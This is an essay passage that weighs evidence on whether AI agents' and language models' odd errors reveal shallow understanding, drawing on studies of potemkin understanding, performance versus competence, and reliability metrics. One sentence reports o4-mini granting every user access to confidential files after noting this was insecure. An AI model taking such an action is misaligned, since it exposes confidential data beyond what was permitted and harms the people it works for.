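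In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that agents are driven by "mimicry" and don't understand what they are doing. His essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* traces many failures of language models to their lack of world models, meaning explicit internal representations of things and how they relate. Marcus starts from how the systems work and treats their flaws as the expected result. The flaws support his view only if a system with real understanding would be unlikely to have them.

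### Why people distrust erratic performers

*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) offers a reason why the sceptical argument is persuasive. No one can watch a doctor or a pilot in every possible situation, so people use signs of understanding to predict how someone will cope with a new case. A novice driver may know only to pull over when the temperature gauge is red, but a mechanic knows that a faulty thermostat can stop the engine fluid from circulating, and can use this to work out an unfamiliar fault.

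On their account, to understand a domain is to have a mental model of how its parts relate, one that makes new cases less surprising. Information theory puts a number on surprise. If someone gave an outcome the probability *P*, their surprise when it happens is:

surprise = −log₂ *P* bits

Suppose a program asks about unsaved changes when the user closes a window. The surprise is 0.15 bits for a user who thought this 90% likely and 3.3 bits for one who thought it 10% likely. A learner who has picked up superficial regularities may find past examples unsurprising and new ones very surprising, which is close to what shallow competence means for an agent.

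Queloz and Beckmann list several signs of understanding, including explaining things from principles, handling hard cases, answering what-if questions, and making errors that have a pattern. They write that someone without understanding "fails erratically". They also cite Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer, who in 2023 called the brittleness of AI systems, including their unpredictable errors, a key indicator that the systems lack understanding.

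However, the list works best for people, who can hardly show all these signs without understanding the subject. Queloz and Beckmann also allow for "opaque understanding", in which a system predicts very well using a model too complex for anyone to explain or teach. People prefer simple principles partly because they have to convince and teach each other, which a system trained only to predict doesn't have to do. So a system can be strange and hard to follow without being shallow.

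### Tests designed for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) apply the sceptical argument to exams in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. An exam covers a tiny part of a subject, but teachers can trust it because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and good questions reveal those misunderstandings. Developers test models on many of the same exams, but a model that misunderstands in ways people don't could pass without understanding the subject. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

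An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that people answer correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but labels some other text differently from *f*\*.

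A haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose that every person who misunderstands the form believes either that the pattern is 5-8-5 or that any three-line poem counts, while a model accepts any three-line poem with 17 syllables.

| Interpretation | Is a 5-8-5 poem a haiku? | Is a 6-6-5 poem a haiku? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (5-7-5) | No | No |
| A person's wrong rule (5-8-5) | Yes | No |
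| A person's wrong rule (any three lines) | Yes | Yes |
| The model's wrong rule (17 syllables) | No | Yes |

For these people, the 5-8-5 poem is a keystone, because only those who know the correct rule reject it. The model also rejects it, but because the poem has 18 syllables, so it passes the test with the wrong rule.

The example also shows two problems with the framework. First, some people probably believe that any 17 syllables make a haiku, so a researcher can't be sure of having found a keystone without knowing every misunderstanding people have. Second, a test can be valid for models that misunderstand differently from people, as long as its questions catch those misunderstandings too. Here, adding the 6-6-5 poem would be enough. Mancoridis and colleagues write that human tests are valid for models only if models misunderstand as people do, but their formal result shows only that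 this condition is sufficient.

### How often models failed to use what they could define

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone, then had the models use the concept in three ways: deciding whether something was an example, producing an example under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

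| Task | Wrong answers after a correct definition | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | about 28% | 24% to 33% |
| Producing | 40% | 23% to 62% |
| Editing | 40% | 29% to 52% |

The paper reports 55% for classifying, which is twice the actual error rate. It doubles the rate on that task so that guessing, which would be right half the time, scores 100%.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The researchers think no human would show this combination.

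They also tested whether models had a consistent wrong idea of a concept or several conflicting ones. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate query whether it was an example. The judgement contradicted the original answer 11% of the time on average (the paper reports double this rate). Contradictions were much more common in some models than in others, at 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering.

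Another test needed no human graders. For each of a set of exam questions it had answered correctly, a model wrote five related questions and answered them. It then graded those answers, along with others it had deliberately made slightly wrong. About 31% of the time, it rejected an answer it had meant to be correct or accepted one it had made wrong. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then did not accept that answer. Mancoridis and colleagues count every such conflict as a misunderstanding, but some may have been slips, which people who understand a subject also make.

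### Criticism of the potemkin results

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding in people either. It also points out that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, although they say they saw failures that no human who understood the concept would make. The post still accepts the study's results as some evidence that models generalise poorly, and says people would probably do better. However, it understates the models' errors because it halves all the reported error rates, when the paper had doubled only those for classifying.

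People can state a rule and still fail to apply it. Studdiford and Lupyan describe earlier research on people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones. These people often mistook 798 for an odd number, perhaps because two of its three digits are odd.

Some of the tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose one action with an exact probability. In literature, it might have to write a Shakespearean sonnet with a prescribed theme, form and word, which many people who can define a sonnet would fail to do.

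The researchers answered the worry that a definition alone is too easy by also requiring several correct classifications. This improved the results only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. Someone who answers each question correctly 95% of the time would pass that test only about 60% of the time:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The gap between defining and using a concept matters less for computer-use agents than for chatbots. OSWorld checks whether the agent exported the file, so a fluent explanation of exporting can't raise the agent's score. Agents do sometimes fail to act on what they know, as when o4-mini gave every user access to confidential files after writing that this was insecure. A high score on OSWorld would still be misleading if an agent succeeded only because the tasks resembled those it had practised on.

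### Failures that hide an ability

The sceptical argument depends on the assumption that a strange failure reveals what an agent lacks. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against this assumption. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance is what it does in a given situation. For example, in experiments that require no grasping, babies stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they expect things to fall. When they drop their favourite toys, the cause may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

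Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed that obstacle by teaching a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends similar checks before anyone draws deep conclusions from a machine's errors, such as testing people under the machine's limitations. Image classifiers that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled certain meaningless patterns as a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo". These answers seemed bizarre, but when people had to choose from such labels too, they agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.

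Researchers could do the same with computer use by showing a person a still screenshot, asking for the coordinates of a click, and carrying out the click several seconds later. People working this way would probably also click where a moving pop-up used to be. That error seems alien mainly because people normally watch the screen while they move the mouse.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two ways of judging models unfairly by human standards. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a failure always reveals a missing ability, when something else may have caused it. They distinguish three such causes:

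- **Extra demands of the test.** Some small models do badly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, but still assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". They are sensitive to the grammar, but the question adds another task.
- **Too little computation.** A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can generate more intermediate reasoning.
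- **Interference inside the model.** A small network trained on a form of addition had learned a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier still disrupted its results.

"Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a successful method because people don't use it. A model can be competent at addition even if its procedure is unfamiliar, as long as the procedure is general, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums can't handle new ones. Millière and Rathkopf therefore ask whether a strategy is robust and general, not whether it is human-like. They also accept that models can be right for the wrong reasons, so neither success nor failure alone is enough to establish whether a model is competent.

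People may also look more competent in these comparisons than they are. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens such comparisons. In Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday-reasoning experiment, people often failed after a one-word change to a question. Models with less human-like errors were not necessarily less competent on this test. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of the changed questions correctly and GPT-5.2 87%, compared with 71% for people, although both models' errors resembled people's less than those of some weaker models did.

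Studdiford and Lupyan go further and argue that everyday human reasoning relies heavily on matching patterns. They identified neurons in the models that responded to the specific content of a question and others that responded to its abstract structure. When they interfered with these neurons, the results suggested that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the models' human-like answers. They couldn't run this experiment on people, so their conclusion about human reasoning is indirect. But if it is right, relying on familiar patterns is also part of ordinary human competence, and how shallow competence is depends on how easily success breaks down.

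The distinction between performance and competence can become an excuse for any failure, since a defender of agents could always blame the mouse, the screenshot or the instructions. The excuse is justified only if removing the supposed obstacle improves the result. Firestone describes a failure that no such obstacle explained. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another, but remained at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find the second task trivial, and neither the available answers nor the sharpness of human vision explained the difference between people and the networks.

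### A blind user, a slider and a new wallpaper

The blind and low-vision participants in the Windows recordings completed most of the tasks, though they might have seemed lost to a sighted person who saw only their keystrokes. Unfamiliar methods are therefore poor evidence of weak understanding.

The groups differed in their errors as well as their methods, so the comparison holds even if the argument is only about errors. The blind and low-vision participants failed to record part of the screen, but hardly anyone would infer that they didn't understand what a recording was. People's errors depend on their equipment as well as their understanding, and the same is true of agents.

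An agent might be able to set a computer's volume to 30% with a typed command but not by dragging the slider. The failed drag is weak evidence about whether it knows what volume is. Researchers could test this by letting it use the arrow keys or type a number into a box. Bu and colleagues did something similar when they gave GPT-5.1 a small model to locate targets for it. Its success rate rose sharply, so poor aim had been hiding much of what it could do.

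The successful command needs checking too, because the agent may have reproduced a line it had seen many times. A better test would be to ask the agent to halve the current volume, which requires reading the setting and calculating the new one. If an employer's software has no command line, an agent that can't drag is unsuitable for the job, however well it understands the task.

Changing the wallpaper suits the sceptical argument better because it leaves the task unchanged. If an agent's success depends on the wallpaper, the agent is relying on something irrelevant. But agents also fail on some repeats when nothing has changed, so one failure after a change proves little. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing the success rate after a harmless change by the rate before it, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. They change date formats,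 for example, and reword "cancel my subscription" as "end my plan".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 became only slightly less reliable when researchers altered the OSWorld desktop, so most of its success did not depend on how the desktop looked. The drop may have come from icons that were harder to see, which would be a problem of perception rather than understanding.

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it is to separate these explanations, because a change that looks cosmetic to a person can make a task harder for a model. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? GPT-3 did well on such puzzles. Melanie Mitchell (2025) reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when she and Martha Lewis shuffled the alphabet or replaced letters with symbols, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.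 The researchers who had reported GPT-3's success replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which models do poorly without a tool such as a program. Millière and Rathkopf add that people also have to keep track of positions, but can glance back at the alphabet.

Researchers can also look for shallow competence in an agent's successes. Mitchell and colleagues gave people and three reasoning models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When people solved a puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. Some models relied on the numbers that encoded the colours, though the numbers were irrelevant to the puzzle. But when the models received images, they sometimes stated the right rule and still failed because they misjudged the size of the grid.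 Scoring only the answers would therefore overestimate the models in some cases and underestimate them in others.

### Regular errors and erratic ones

An agent's errors can be alien because they follow a rule that people don't follow, or because they seem to follow no rule. Qwen's misplaced clicks in an enlarged view were regular, since anyone who knew that it used full-desktop coordinates could predict them. An error is erratic if no known feature of the task or situation predicts it. That judgement may turn out to be wrong, as it did for the teacher who thought a boy's consistently wrong sums were random.

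Queloz and Beckmann treat patterned errors as a sign of understanding, but whether they are depends largely on the pattern. A person who applies a good theory beyond its limits makes regular errors, and so does a pupil who never borrows in subtraction. Qwen's coordinate error concerns how it handled its input and is little evidence of how well it understands Windows. If an agent always declared a return complete after seeing a confirmation message, even when the order status contradicted it, the error would be stronger evidence of how well it understands the task.

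Some regular errors are direct evidence of shallow competence. Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more errors on otherwise equivalent tasks when the correct answer consisted of words it had probably seen less often in training. Its success therefore depended partly on familiarity. Researchers could test agents for the same pattern by giving them a familiar program and an unfamiliar one with the same functions and equally clear controls.

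Erratic errors are weaker evidence about understanding. An expert who occasionally clicks the wrong button still understands the program, and an agent's results can vary because it chose a different plan early on. The case for shallow competence is stronger if failures become frequent whenever the details of a task change, because success then seems tied to the familiar details.

For reliability, the cause of failures matters less than whether users can anticipate or catch them. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of tasks. One always fails on the tenth of tasks that involve dragging, and the other has a 10% chance of failing on any task. Users can anticipate the first agent's failures more easily.

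| | Fails whenever it has to drag | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 90% | 90% |
| Success on tasks without dragging | 100% | 90% |
| At least two of three runs succeed | 90% | 97.2% |

A user who knows about the dragging problem can do the tasks that involve dragging and trust the agent with the rest. Repeating a task doesn't help with that agent, but it does help with the one that fails at random, as long as the user can compare the results and a failed run does no harm.

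The agent itself could also warn users by stating how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues test how useful these warnings are by pairing each success with each failure and counting how often the agent was more confident in the success. If an agent was 90% and 80% confident in two successes and 85% confident in one failure, it ranked one of the two pairs correctly and scores 0.5, no better than chance. An agent with a high score can be safe to use even if no outsider could predict its errors, because it flags the doubtful cases.

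### Whether later models will make the same errors

Developers can try to remove a regular error once they have identified it. Older image classifiers often judged pictures by texture, so they labelled a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Firestone describes how researchers retrained such networks on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the right label, and the networks then classified the cat by its shape. They were able to learn to use shape, even though their earlier reliance on texture had produced a distinctly non-human error.

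Fixing the known examples of an error may leave other examples in place. Scott Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, observed that most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier versions of GPT soon disappeared in later models. Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely, but saw no reason to think that the models had gained "cognitive models of the world". He thought they had mainly learned from more data about how people use words.

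That exchange concerned much older systems, but the two positions lead to different predictions about new agents. If training fixes only the cases it covers, agents should keep failing on new variations of the same task, but if it improves their grasp of the task, they should handle those variations too. The gap between agents' results on Linux and on iOS gives the sceptics some support, though the gestures on iOS may be hard for reasons unrelated to understanding.

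Erratic errors may be more persistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and the usefulness of stated confidence, and neither of their benchmarks involved operating a screen. Still, a company that replaces its agent with a more accurate one should measure how often the new agent fails on tasks it has solved before.
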